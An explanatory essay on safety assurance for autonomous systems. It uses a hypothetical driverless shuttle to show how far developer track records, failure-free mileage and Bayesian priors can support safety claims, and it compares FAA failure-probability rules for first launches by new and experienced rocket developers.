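# Independent safety assurance for autonomous systems and the role of developer track records

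## What is judged when a system is called safe

Safety assurance means giving people justified confidence that a system's risk is acceptably low. Engineers have done this for aircraft, railways and chemical plants for decades. It is harder for autonomous systems, which sense, decide and act for long stretches without a person controlling each step. Examples include driverless cars, rockets that steer themselves, software that reads medical scans, and AI agents that do office work. Before such a system is used among people, somebody has to decide whether it is safe enough, and that person often knows more about the company that built it than about the system itself. People therefore look at track records, because a company with a good record seems a safer choice than one with a bad record. The questions here are how much a company's record should count and who besides the company should check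 that the system is safe.

In a hypothetical case, a company has run twelve driverless shuttles for six years on a loop between a railway station and a business park. The city is dry and flat, the shuttles stay below 25 miles an hour, and nobody has died. The company now wants to launch a redesigned shuttle in a second city, on a route with winter snow, trams in the road and a school. The new model has different sensors, retrained software for detecting people and vehicles, and a top speed of 40 miles an hour. The company's representative tells the city council that its shuttles have run for six years without a death.

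The council first has to decide whether it is judging the product, the process or the organisation. The product is this particular vehicle, running this software on these streets. The process is how the engineers searched for hazards, wrote requirements, ran tests and approved changes. Judging the organisation includes looking at who can halt a launch, how much money goes to maintenance, and what managers do when a test engineer brings bad news.

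A good verdict on one of these does not guarantee a good verdict on another. Careful engineers can miss a hazard that nobody imagined, and a careless team can go six years without an accident through luck. A company can also do everything right until launch day and then lay off the people who read the incident logs. *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026), a University of York manual for engineers, defines "assure" as "ensure and demonstrate". The manual covers activities from the first concept to verification and stops before deployment. The safety of a shuttle built exactly to the manual would still depend, for years, on how the company handled updates, worn sensors and complaints.

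The council also cannot judge the vehicle apart from the place where it operates. *The Safety of Autonomy* (McDermid, Calinescu and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a humanoid robot that helps in a retirement home and may be physically identical to one in a factory, though the hazards differ completely. It also notes that driverless trains such as London's Docklands Light Railway have good safety records, but run where barriers keep people off the track and signals control the traffic. Their record reflects these protections as well as the trains, just as the old shuttle's six-year record reflects its quiet loop as well as the shuttle.

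### Unreasonable risk

No one can guarantee that an autonomous shuttle will never hurt anyone, so engineers define safety as the absence of unreasonable risk. In *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, Koopman and Widen (2024) trace this phrase through the definitions in ISO 26262, an international standard for road vehicles. The standard defines risk as a combination of the probability and severity of harm, and harm as physical injury to people. A risk is unreasonable if it is unacceptable in its context "according to valid societal moral concepts". This leaves the hardest part of the definition, deciding which risks are acceptable, to society.

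The public often understands "safe" in a stricter sense. *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk* (Nolte, Brettin and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes an absolute notion of safety, which tolerates no risk, from a relative one, which tolerates a sufficiently low risk. Dictionaries and some legal writing lean towards the absolute notion and technical standards towards the relative one, so a councillor and an engineer can agree that the shuttle must be "safe" and mean different things. *Toward a Harmonized Approach* (2025), a paper on how to argue that an automated vehicle is safe, recommends that developers state the remaining risk openly so that nobody expects zero. That seems right, if only because a company that promises zero risk will have broken its promise when the first injury occurs.

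Whether a system counts as safe depends on whose definition the council adopts. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which governs fully automated vehicles, defines a risk as unreasonable if it is higher overall, for occupants and other road users, than with "a competently and carefully driven manual vehicle". This is a demanding version of the human benchmark, because the average driver is sometimes drunk or tired. The human benchmark is the rate of the same kind of incident among human drivers in comparable conditions. UL 4600, a standard written for autonomous vehicles, defines a system as safe if its remaining risk is acceptable under the criteria in its own safety case. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in stated conditions. Koopman and Widen note that this gives latitude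 to whoever writes the case, usually the developer.

Koopman and Widen also doubt that causing less total harm than human drivers is enough. Good comparisons are hard to construct, and a total doesn't show who bears the risk. The San Francisco Fire Department reported 74 cases of robotaxis interfering with its work, 11 of them around the Tenderloin, a small, disadvantaged district. The district also has some of the busiest emergency crews in the country, which may explain much of the cluster. Still, one neighbourhood could fare badly even if the city-wide average were good, and a council might reasonably call that unacceptable.

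The move to a new city matters so much because it changes how often a fault can endanger someone. According to Nolte and colleagues, the probability of harm depends on how often a fault appears, how long the system operates where someone could get hurt, and how likely it is that somebody or something brings the situation under control. Suppose the shuttle's software loses sight of pedestrians for a few seconds once in every 10,000 hours of driving. On the old loop, a pedestrian is close enough to be in danger 1% of the time, so the fault endangers someone about once in a million hours. Twelve shuttles running ten hours a day for six years cover some 263,000 hours, so this has most likely never happened. On the new route, past the school, a pedestrian is close 30% of the time. The same fault would endanger someone about once in 33,000 hours, or more than once a year for a fleet of the same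 size, even though the vehicle has not changed. The calculation also leaves out the higher speed on the new route, which makes each such event harder to control and its outcome worse.

Those hours are the fleet's exposure, the amount of operation, in miles, flights, hours or tasks, over which incidents are counted. A count means very little without it, since a fleet that has never operated also has no deaths. An incident is an event in which the system caused harm or breached a safety requirement. A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not. Near misses happen far more often than deaths, so they provide information sooner, provided that someone recognises and records them.

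The boundary is less clear than these definitions suggest. Many of the San Francisco cases involved no crash. A robotaxi that met a situation it could not handle might stop, which lowers its chance of a collision but can block a fire engine behind it. Nobody definitively showed that any of the cases led to an injury. If the rules require vehicles to give way to fire engines, the blockage is an incident. If only harm to people counts, it is a near miss at most. Under a narrow reading of ISO 26262, it might not count at all, because the vehicle did what its designers intended.

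The operational design domain is the set of places, speeds, weather and other conditions in which a system is meant to work. For the old shuttle, it was a dry loop at 25 miles an hour. Older approaches to safety implicitly relied on people to keep a machine within its limits, as a pilot does by staying on the ground when a storm is ahead. A driverless shuttle has no such person aboard. Koopman and Widen argue that it must itself avoid leaving its domain, and must respond acceptably when a sudden change in conditions puts it outside, such as snow starting to fall halfway through a trip.

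### Three histories under one name

When the representative says "track record", the council might take it to mean the product record, which is the operating history of the system under judgement, including its exposure, incidents and failures. This record bears most directly on the verdict, but it is almost empty for the new shuttle, which has driven some test miles and carried no passengers. The shuttle can build up a real record only by driving among the people the council wants to protect. Statistical methods can estimate how many miles without failure would be enough, and the number is discouragingly large for deaths because they are rare.

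A system's track record is harder to interpret when its design keeps changing. Fitting new door handles is no reason to restart the record, but retraining the software that recognises pedestrians probably should restart it, at least in part. Many software updates fall somewhere between the two.

The representative offered the performance of an earlier product as evidence, and it deserves some weight. The two shuttles may share brakes, control-room staff and testing methods, and a team that has run one service for six years has presumably learned about hazards such as wet leaves and impatient cyclists. But the redesign may have replaced the very parts responsible for that record, and the old route may never have tested the parts that stayed. Koopman and Widen describe a robotaxi that was following a long bus with a pivot in the middle and drove into its back half, because the software tracked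 the front half and disregarded the back. No amount of driving in a city without such buses would have revealed that fault. A company also chooses which of its earlier products to show a council, and may not mention a model it withdrew early.

A developer's record consists of the performance of its earlier products and the company's own conduct. Conduct includes whether the company has told regulators the truth, kept to the conditions of its permits, and repaired the causes of failures instead of arguing about them. *Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems* (Chance, Abeywickrama and colleagues, 2023) deals mostly with qualities of the system, such as reliability and security, but adds that an assessor should also consider the principles of the people and companies behind it. It cites a view of trust based on competence, management commitment and the provision of reasonable assurance.

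The best reason to look at a company's conduct is that the company controls nearly all the other evidence. It owns the logs, decides what to record as a near miss, and writes the first account of every crash. If it has hidden bad news before, the council should discount its mileage figures and test results too. Good conduct should count for less, because an honest company can still build a dangerous shuttle, and owners and managers change. A company that logs every near miss may also look worse on paper than a rival that logs few, so taking the record at face value would penalise the behaviour that a regulator most wants.

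### Who gives the verdict

In some places the council would have little say, because the law assigns the decision to someone else. Under type approval, an authority must approve a vehicle design before anyone sells or uses it. The European Commission's regulation sets out the procedures for approving fully automated vehicles. Nolte and colleagues observe that type approval obliges governments to write workable rules before the technology arrives, which can delay its introduction. Under self-certification, the American system, the maker declares that its product meets the rules and the authority checks afterwards. Koopman and Widen explain that the federal standards deal mainly with conventional vehicle features. A shuttle could therefore meet all of them without any federal regulator having examined how it drives.

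Newer rules cover more than the vehicle. In June 2026 a United Nations forum approved what *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (UN News, 2026) calls the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving. For the product, manufacturers must show that the driving system poses no unreasonable risk and performs at least as well as a competent human driver. For the process, their test environments, including simulations, must meet credibility criteria. Manufacturers must also run an audited safety management system, which is a set of standing procedures for finding, reducing and monitoring risk. A companion draft on approving such vehicles counts as adopted unless objections stop it within six months (United Nations, 2026), and that period was still open in early December 2026.

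Under any regime, a safety verdict is more credible when the assessor has nothing to gain from a favourable one. Strictly defined, independent assurance is done by people who do not answer to those who gain from a favourable verdict, but in practice independence is a matter of degree.

The shuttle company might have a separate safety team that writes none of the driving software and reports to someone other than the head of the shuttle programme. The team can read every log and sit in every meeting, but the company pays its members and the chief executive can overrule them. An outside assessor, such as a certification firm, has other clients and a reputation to protect. But the shuttle company chooses and pays the assessor, and decides by contract which files it will open. Economists have run experiments on how this arrangement affects auditors' honesty. Neither the team nor the assessor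 fully meets the strict definition of independence.

On paper, a regulator is independent of the company it oversees, since it answers to a government and can refuse or withdraw permission. But regulators usually struggle with technical knowledge. Nolte and colleagues list building enough expertise among the main challenges for regulatory bodies, and a regulator without it relies on the company's own explanations. Once it has approved a system, the regulator also has an interest in that decision proving right. A state accident investigator has no approval to defend. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board can subpoena records and criticise both the regulator and the company, but it investigates after a crash and can only recommend changes.

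### Trust and warranted trust

Chance and colleagues distinguish a user's trust in a system from the system's objective trustworthiness, and warn that a mismatch between them can have serious consequences. People may be hurt if they trust an unsafe shuttle, or if they distrust a safe one and drive themselves instead. Trust is warranted when it rests on evidence that would probably have looked different if the system were dangerous.

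Most people do not currently trust driverless cars. In a February 2026 Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 US adults, 71% said they would be not too comfortable or not at all comfortable riding in one (Bishop, 2026, *5% of Americans say they’ve ridden in a driverless car*). Lloyd’s Register Foundation's *Majority of world’s population feel self-driving cars are unsafe* reports a 2021 poll of 125,000 people in 121 countries, in which 65% said they would not feel safe in a car without a human driver and 27% said they would. The share who would feel safe ranged from 45% in Denmark to 8.4% in Indonesia. The surveys used different questions and sampled different populations, so the difference between 65% and 71% does not indicate a trend.

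The Pew survey also found that 40% of people who had ridden in a driverless car would be extremely or very comfortable riding in one, against 5% of those who had not. The ride may have reassured them, or they may have been at ease to begin with. Either way, one smooth ride is almost no evidence about the risk of death, because a vehicle dangerous enough to ban would still give nearly every passenger a smooth ride. The unease of the other 71% is no better evidence of danger, since hardly any of them have seen crash data or a safety case.

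Commenting on the 2021 poll, Ana Macintosh, a researcher at the University of York, wrote that no manufacturer could yet demonstrate the safety of its autonomous system in a way that gave the public and others confidence. She has an interest in that conclusion because she works on a programme that develops methods for such demonstrations. But her description fits the shuttle company. A councillor who has ridden the old model to work every day for six years has a sincere opinion of it, but no good grounds for judging what the new one will do outside the school in the snow.

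## How much failure-free operation can prove

The shuttle company's twelve vehicles ran for a total of 263,000 hours on the old loop without a death, or about 3.9 million miles if they averaged 15 miles an hour. How strongly that record supports the shuttle's safety depends on how likely a dangerous shuttle would be to match it by chance.

Suppose a vehicle has the same probability p of killing someone in every mile it drives, and that what happens in one mile doesn't affect the next. The chance of driving n miles without a death is (1 − p)ⁿ, which for small p is almost exactly e^(−pn). An assessor who wants 95% confidence sets a test that a vehicle with a death rate above p would pass less than 5% of the time. Since e^(−3) is about 0.05, the test must run for about 3/p miles without a death.

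*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the American research organisation RAND, applies this calculation to figures for human drivers. American roads saw 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, so a driverless fleet would need to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show that it is no deadlier than human drivers. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. The twelve shuttles, at their old pace, would take about 420 years. Large robotaxi fleets have since made such distances achievable, but only by carrying the public while their operators collect the evidence.

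By the same rule, the shuttles' six years without a death support 95% confidence only that they kill fewer than 76 people per 100 million miles, a limit about 70 times the American average. Shuttles ten times as deadly as the average driver would have had about a two-in-three chance of finishing the six years without a death.

The 95% means that a bad vehicle would fail the test at least 95% of the time. It is not the probability that a vehicle that passed is good. If manufacturers submitted only bad vehicles, up to one in twenty would still pass, and all of those would be bad.

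The 275 million miles are also a minimum, because the calculation assumes that nobody dies. To estimate a fleet's death rate to within 20%, an assessor has to observe about 96 deaths. Kalra and Paddock calculate that a fleet as safe as human drivers would drive 8.8 billion miles before that many deaths occurred.

Injuries are a more practical measure. American drivers caused 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles in 2013, so 3/p is about 3.9 million miles, almost exactly what the shuttles have driven. If they injured nobody over that distance, the company has barely enough evidence to claim an injury rate no worse than the average driver's, although that rate is easier to achieve on a slow, quiet loop. The representative mentioned only deaths, so the council should ask about injuries.

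Aviation engineers faced the same problem long before driverless cars. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli considered a flight computer with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. Such a computer runs for about ten billion hours, on average, before it fails. One test unit would take 1.14 million years to accumulate that many hours, and 10,000 units running side by side would take 114 years.

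Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, argued that someone who knows only that a system has run for some period without failing should give even odds that it will last as long again. On that view, the council should give even odds that another six years on the old loop would pass without a death. Most people would be more confident than that about a slow shuttle, because they know something about brakes and low-speed crashes. Littlewood and Strigini concluded that very high confidence after a feasible test has to come mostly from such beliefs held before the test, and that these need a scientific foundation.

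### Counting what the assessor already believes

An assessor can use Bayesian statistics to combine earlier beliefs with test results. The assessor spreads probability over the possible death rates before the test (the prior), then shifts it towards the rates that best fit the results (the posterior). But a test with no deaths carries little information, so the answer depends heavily on the exact shape of the prior, which hardly anyone can justify.

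In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor states only the prior beliefs they can defend, and the calculation uses the least favourable prior that fits them. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) applies this method to a driverless car whose makers aim to make it 100 times safer than human drivers. Before any road testing, the assessor is 90% confident that the car meets this goal. The assessor also sets a lower limit on the fatality rate of one death in 10¹⁵ miles, because a tyre can burst on a motorway even if the software is perfect.

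Infinitely many priors fit those two statements. If the road test produces no deaths, the least favourable prior assigns the full 90% probability to the car only just meeting the goal, and the other 10% to it being very slightly deadlier than human drivers. A slightly deadlier car is the hardest bad car to tell from a good one, because a clean record would soon rule out a much deadlier car, which would probably have killed someone during the test.

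The rest is arithmetic with odds. Write θ for the starting confidence, ε for the death rate that the makers aim at and p for the human rate. After n death-free miles, the odds that the car is no deadlier than a human driver are at least

θ/(1 − θ) × e^((p − ε)n).

Raising confidence from 90% to 95% means raising the odds from 9:1 to 19:1. This slightly more than doubles the odds and takes about 69 million miles of driving.

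The 69 million miles is a quarter of Kalra and Paddock's RAND figure, and the whole reduction comes from the 90% starting confidence. An assessor who began at 10% would need 476 million miles. By the same formula, one who began at 50% would need about 273 million, almost the same as the RAND figure, and one who began at 95% would need none. A company that advertises 69 million miles as sufficient is therefore asking people to accept the 90% starting confidence.

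With one death in the test, the formula gives a required distance of about 1.6 billion miles instead of 69 million. The least favourable prior now puts the 90% on the best possible rate, and a death counts heavily against that rate because a nearly perfect car would hardly ever kill anyone. The simpler calculation without a prior rises only from 275 million miles to about 435 million. A strong prior belief therefore reduces the mileage needed if no one dies, but greatly increases it after a death.

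### From the old shuttle to the new one

The company wants its miles on the old loop to count towards the new route. Zhao and colleagues extended the method to cases like this, where a developer changes the vehicle or moves it to another city. The assessor keeps the 90% confidence in the old version and also states the probability that the new version is no worse than the old. The target is again 95% confidence that the new version is no deadlier than a human driver.

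If the assessor is certain that the new version is no worse than the old one, every old mile counts in full, so 69 million death-free miles on the old version are enough. At 99% certainty, the new version needs about 19 million death-free miles of its own, and at 80% it needs about 170 million.

The least favourable prior explains why one percentage point of doubt costs so much. At 99% certainty, it contains three possibilities:

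- Both versions only just meet the goal (89%).
- Both are slightly deadlier than human drivers (10%).
- The old version is nearly perfect and the new one is slightly deadlier than human drivers (1%).

Each mile the old version drives without a death makes the second possibility less likely, because a vehicle that bad would be increasingly likely to have killed someone. Only miles on the new version can make the third less likely, because in that case the old version would have had a clean record anyway.

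At 80% certainty, the third possibility starts at 20%, and no distance driven by the old version can raise confidence in the new one above 78%. After billions of miles, a perfect record for the old version starts to count against the new one. Zhao and colleagues call this the "too good to be true" case. The old version looks nearly perfect, so the favourable comparison the assessor relied on becomes less believable.

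The new version needs 170 million miles, compared with 69 million for a vehicle with no predecessor, because its assessor starts from a weaker belief. The 69 million figure is for an assessor who has 90% confidence in the vehicle under test. The assessor of the new version has claimed only that it is probably no worse than another vehicle.

The shuttle company falls short on every input to the formula. Its record covers 3.9 million miles, and nobody has justified 90% confidence that the old shuttle is 100 times safer than a human driver. Few engineers, if any, would be 99% sure that a faster shuttle, in snow and beside a school, is no worse than a slow one on a dry loop. Even if the council accepted both percentages, the company would still need about 75 million death-free miles on the new route under the formula, which would take twelve shuttles more than a century at the old pace.

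The case is easier when the conditions change but the vehicle does not. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, August 2026) works through an example in which the same vehicle stays in the same city and winter turns to summer. The assessor wants to know whether the vehicle fails in fewer than one in 1,000 scenarios, which are short sequences of traffic events. The assessor begins 80% confident that it fails in at most one in 10,000 in either season, and 90% confident that summer is no worse than winter. The reason given for the 90% is that difficult scenarios make up 9% of the summer driving and 14% of the winter driving.

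On these assumptions, 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios replace about 120 summer ones. After 200 summer scenarios, adding the 1,000 winter ones raises confidence from 84.4% to 89.9%. Further winter driving would add almost nothing, because the assessor's starting beliefs limit how far winter results can raise confidence.

An exchange rate of roughly eight to one is a useful saving, and better than discarding the old evidence or counting all of it. But the rate would change with every input, and the 90% is still a judgement because no calculation derives it from the 14% and the 9%. The example also involves a move to easier conditions, whereas the shuttle is moving to harder ones with a redesigned vehicle. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues leave changes to the vehicle for later work.

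### Miles that are too much alike

All these calculations treat each mile or scenario as an independent trial. But a shuttle on the old loop passes the same crossing and bus shelter dozens of times a day. If it completes one lap safely on a dry morning, it will probably complete the next one safely too, so the thousandth lap is much less informative than the first.

Salako (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, warns that ignoring even slight correlation between failures can, in the worst case, lead to dangerously optimistic claims. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) describes another worst case in which, under some prior beliefs, a cautious assessor's confidence eventually falls as failure-free runs accumulate, because a long streak could also come from a system that is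 not quite good enough and whose successes come in streaks. Few councils will need to worry about that. For most, the lesson is that 3.9 million miles on one loop are weaker evidence than the same distance on varied roads.

Poor records weaken the evidence further. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) considers an assessor who knows that two failures occurred but not what kind they were. To be conservative, the assessor must calculate the confidence for each possible combination of kinds and use the lowest result. A company with vague logs can therefore claim less confidence than one that drove the same distance and recorded what went wrong.

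### Software updates

The least realistic assumption is that the death rate is constant, because developers keep changing the software while they test it. Zhao and colleagues defend it only as a first approximation, for a vehicle with a simple safety system that is separate from the learning software and might only bring the vehicle to a safe stop. If that system doesn't change and catches nearly all dangerous errors, the overall death rate may stay roughly constant. Even then, an update changes which errors the safety system has to catch.

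Most updates are meant to improve the vehicle, and on average they probably do, but that gives little assurance about the latest one. Littlewood and Strigini point out that there is no upper limit on how much a bad repair can raise the failure rate. They see no way to gain high confidence in a repair except to run the repaired software for a long time and watch for failures.

Developers sometimes point to a trend instead, such as a steady fall in how often test drivers have to take over. Zhao and colleagues consider such trends useful for planning tests but unsuitable for deciding whether a vehicle is safe. If the latest update made the vehicle much worse, the trend won't show it until the next failure. Test drivers also miss some dangers and intervene unnecessarily, and they may watch less closely as the software improves.

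Extrapolating from a program's past improvement doesn't avoid the long testing needed for very high reliability either. Butler and Finelli examined a program whose chance of failing on each input had dropped from 98% to under 0.1% over its first six recorded stages of repair. At that rate of improvement, engineers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the aviation standard, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

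The two-version formula shows roughly how quickly old miles lose their value as evidence. Suppose the company updates its software every month, and an engineer is 99% sure each time that the update has made nothing worse. If the doubts are independent and no later update makes up for a bad one, after a year the engineer can be only 89% sure that the current software is no worse than the original. If confidence in the original started at 90%, its miles alone can no longer support 95% confidence in the current version once the engineer is less than about 95.5% sure that it is no worse. This happens at the fifth update. Miles driven by the versions in between would help, but each later update casts doubt on those as well. A council given a mileage figure should ask which version of the software drove those miles.

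A fatal crash makes the conflict sharper. Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, observe that the redesign after a death could make the earlier data obsolete. The company then has to choose between keeping a record that includes a death and repairing the software, which would lose it much of that record. It should repair the software, and nobody should then let it cite the old miles as if nothing had changed.

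Aircraft developers face a similar shortage of evidence and deal with it by expanding in stages. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) contrasts perhaps 1,000 test flights before certification with the more than 62 million flights that the Airbus A320 family had already made. No test programme could support a prediction over so many flights, but the certifying authority needs confidence only in the first six months of a small fleet's operation. If those months go well, they support confidence in the next six months, when the fleet is larger. Salako (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, derives the worst-case probability that software will operate without failure through such a future period.

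The council could do something similar by starting with two shuttles, in summer, at 20 miles an hour and away from the school. The first passengers and pedestrians would still face a risk when there was the least evidence, so the council would also need good reasons for confidence before the first day. A major update between two stages would bring back much of the original doubt.

### Who sets the starting confidence

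In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a December 2025 message to a mailing list of safety engineers, one of Zhao's co-authors defends the use of prior beliefs, arguing that judging a vehicle on its accident-free miles alone is unrealistic because nobody would develop one without many precautions. The co-author also concedes that strong claims remain hard to prove, and that confidence after safe operation depends heavily on confidence beforehand.

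The developer has a strong motive to exaggerate the starting figure, because raising it from 10% to 90% saves about 407 million miles of test driving, and raising it to 95% eliminates the need for any. Conservative Bayesian inference guards against a badly shaped prior, but it can't correct an inflated starting figure. Someone who can inspect the supporting evidence and doesn't benefit from a high figure should therefore set it before seeing the road results.

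The simple safety system is the most promising source of that evidence, because engineers can check a device that only has to stop the vehicle far more thoroughly than software that has learned from millions of images. Zhao and colleagues would base the starting figure on how many similar systems that passed similar checks turned out to be free of dangerous faults after long use. That is the right question, but the industry has collected little of the data needed to answer it. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) looked back after twenty years and found little hard evidence that recommended engineering practices produce reliable systems. Nobody was recording how often a property that engineers had "proved" later turned out to be false.

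Simulation can add some confidence if the simulator resembles the real world. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS*, tested a self-driving golf cart in a virtual street and on rollers in a laboratory. In the laboratory, the software often classified a panel with a printed picture of a car as a bed. The cart also had trouble detecting obstacles in its camera's blind spot, and one mistaken braking command brought it to a complete stop. None of these problems had appeared in the virtual street. The test setup was partly responsible for the misclassification, since the picture had a wide white border, and the cart was at an early stage of development. Still, a company that had run only the simulation would have started with too much confidence.

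The company might also cite its earlier products as a reason for a high starting figure. Littlewood and Strigini calculated that, for someone with no other information, a development method that has succeeded n times out of n has a probability of (n + 1)/(n + 2) of succeeding next time. One success gives 67%, and it takes eight to reach 90%. These figures are probably too high, because the calculation treats all the products as equally difficult, and Littlewood and Strigini knew of no convincing way to measure how similar two pieces of software are.

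In Zhao and colleagues' example, an earlier product is a success if it is 100 times safer than a human driver. By the 3/p rule, a company would need about 27.5 billion death-free miles to show this for one product with 95% confidence. The shuttle company's only earlier product has driven 3.9 million miles.

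## Whether a developer's past products predict its next one

The shuttle company has only one earlier product, too few to show how well a company's past predicts its future. Rockets are a better test case because new models fail often enough to compile useful statistics, and the failures are hard to hide. American regulators also have to quantify how much a rocket builder's history matters.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which licenses commercial launches in the United States, needs a rocket's probability of failure to work out the danger to the public. eCFR's *Safety Requirements*, part of the online edition of US federal regulations, allows a launch only if the expected number of casualties among the general public is at most 0.0001, or one per 10,000 such launches. In simplified form, the expected number is the probability that the rocket fails multiplied by the average number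 of casualties a failure would cause. Engineers can estimate the casualties from the flight path, the likely debris and a map of where people live. The probability of failure is much harder to estimate for a rocket that has never flown.

Section 450.131 of the rules sets out the evidence an applicant must use to estimate a vehicle's probability of failure. For a vehicle with fewer than two flights, the estimate must account for all earlier flights of vehicles "developed and launched or reentered in similar circumstances", which can include other companies' rockets. The applicant then divides the probability among the phases of the flight, and this division must also fit the data from the developer's own earlier vehicles, components and tests, which may include its team's experience.

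### Newcomers and experienced builders

The FAA's *Guide to Probability of Failure Analysis for New Expendable Launch Vehicles* (2005) gives failure rates for the first and second launches of new rockets worldwide from 1980 to 2002. Operators with no previous successful launch failed in 8 of 11 attempts (73%), while experienced developers failed in 5 of 18 (28%).

The true failure rates could be higher than the rates in these small samples, so the guide uses the upper end of a 60% confidence interval as the starting estimate. For newcomers, this is 86%, the failure rate at which 11 launches would have only a 20% chance of producing eight or fewer failures. For experienced developers, the estimate is 40%.

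The gap can determine whether a launch goes ahead. Suppose a rocket flies mostly over the sea, so that a failure would cause 0.0002 casualties on average. The expected number of casualties is 0.00008 with the experienced builder's 40% failure probability, which is within the limit, and 0.00017 with the newcomer's 86%, which is too high. The newcomer would have to find a route over fewer people, reduce the harm from a failure, or persuade the FAA to lower its estimate of the failure probability, which the agency can do case by case under the guide.

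In 2000, the FAA proposed a simpler method, with a failure probability of 31% for the first 15 flights of any rocket and 10% for the next 15. The later method assigns newcomers a much higher failure probability, based on 29 launches. If experience made no difference, chance would produce a split at least this unlikely about 3% of the time (Fisher's exact test, two-sided). That is reasonable evidence of a real difference, but it is fragile, because the figure would be 12% if one of the newcomers' eight failures had been a success.

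The launches are also not fully independent, because one design fault can destroy both the first and the second rocket of a new model. The 11 launches may therefore carry less information than 11 launches of separate designs would. If the FAA applied its wording strictly, a newcomer left the group after a success but stayed in it for its next attempt after a failure, which would give the worst newcomers more launches in the count.

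Rocket size may explain part of the gap. The Aerospace Corporation (2019), which predicts launch reliability for US national security missions, drew on more than 800 American and European launches and found that small and heavy rockets had done worse than medium ones. If newcomers tend to start with small rockets, some of their failures may come from the kind of rocket they build.

Two outside teams reviewed a draft of the guide for the FAA and the Air Force. They judged the approach technically valid given how little data existed. One team found that parts of it did not meet the standards of classical statistics, but concluded that nobody could fully meet them with so few relevant launches.

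### Which launches count as similar

NASA's figures for experienced developers look far better. In *Synthesizing a New Launch Vehicle Failure Probability Based on Historical Flight Data*, Cross and Vesely (2018) found 15 failures in 151 launches, or 10%, among the first two flights of new launch vehicles from 1980 to 2017. The FAA's method would put the upper limit at about 13%, a third of the 40% in the 2005 guide.

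The two samples differ in several ways. Cross and Vesely counted a rocket as new if it had a significant modification, such as a new engine or upper stage. Their list includes 29 versions of the Delta rocket, and a new version of a familiar rocket is presumably less likely to fail than a completely new design. Their list covers American rockets, whereas the FAA's figures cover rockets worldwide. Cross and Vesely also required a developer to have at least five successful launches, whereas the FAA counted a developer as experienced if it had produced at least one vehicle with an estimated failure probability of 33% or less. According to the guide's table, two launches without a failure are enough to meet the FAA's threshold.

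Statisticians call this choice of comparison the reference-class problem. A reference class is the set of past cases that someone treats as similar enough to predict a new one. A rocket maker planning a new upper stage could cite the 10% and a sceptical regulator could cite the 28%, and both could fairly say they used the record of experienced developers. For a wider class, the first flights of new rockets, the failure rate in Slingshot's launch database is 45%, according to the company's *ISAR Spectrum maiden failure*.

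The figures for newcomers vary as much. The FAA's August 2025 draft guidance, *Probability of Failure Analysis*, includes a larger sample of first and second flights by new operators, with 19 failures in 67 launches (28%). The 2005 guide gives the same rate for experienced developers. But the draft splits these 67 launches into three groups, by whether the operator had ever built a rocket and whether the vehicle used a brand-new engine. One group had 10 failures in 14 launches, and the other two together had 9 in 53.

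| Early launches of new rockets | Source | Failures | Failure rate | Upper limit by the 2005 method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomers, 1980–2002 | FAA guide | 8 of 11 | 73% | 86% |
| Experienced developers, 1980–2002 | FAA guide | 5 of 18 | 28% | 40% |
| Experienced developers, including modified models, 1980–2017 | Cross and Vesely | 15 of 151 | 10% | 13% |
| All new operators | FAA draft | 19 of 67 | 28% | 34% |
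| New operators, highest-risk group | FAA draft | 10 of 14 | 71% | 83% |

The gap between the highest-risk group and the other new operators is much stronger evidence than the 2005 comparison. If someone had chosen the groups in advance, chance would produce it only about once in 5,000 times. An analyst who tried several groupings of the launches before settling on one would have exaggerated the difference. However, applicants are asked in the draft to justify their groups by logic as well as statistics, and a team building its first rocket around an untried engine has obvious disadvantages.

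The other new operators had a failure rate of 17%, lower than the experienced developers' rate in the 2005 guide. Being new therefore predicts less than the 8-in-11 figure suggests. A developer's track record seems to matter most in combination with how much of the design is new.

### When the rocket's own flights take over

Under section 450.131, once a vehicle has flown twice, the estimate of its failure probability must account for the outcomes of its own flights. In the 2005 guide, those outcomes largely replace the developer's track record. The estimated probability that the third launch will fail is 28% after two successes, 50% after one success and one failure, and 72% after two failures, regardless of who built the rocket. After eight straight successes, the estimate is 9%.

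Two successful flights therefore cut a newcomer's estimated failure probability from 86% to 28% and erase its disadvantage against an experienced company. That seems too generous, because a rocket that fails 73% of the time would still succeed twice in a row about once in 14 tries. The FAA can raise the estimate if, for example, it finds poor quality control, but only up to 55% for a rocket with this record.

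In its draft guidance, the FAA corrects this by asking operators, in most cases, to keep counting the flights of similar vehicles after the second launch. It no longer prefers the 2005 table because the table ignores what is known about the vehicle and its operator. It describes a Bayesian update as a common way to combine the similar vehicles' record with the vehicle's own. An operator may drop the other vehicles' flights only once its own rocket has flown often enough to demonstrate a different failure rate.

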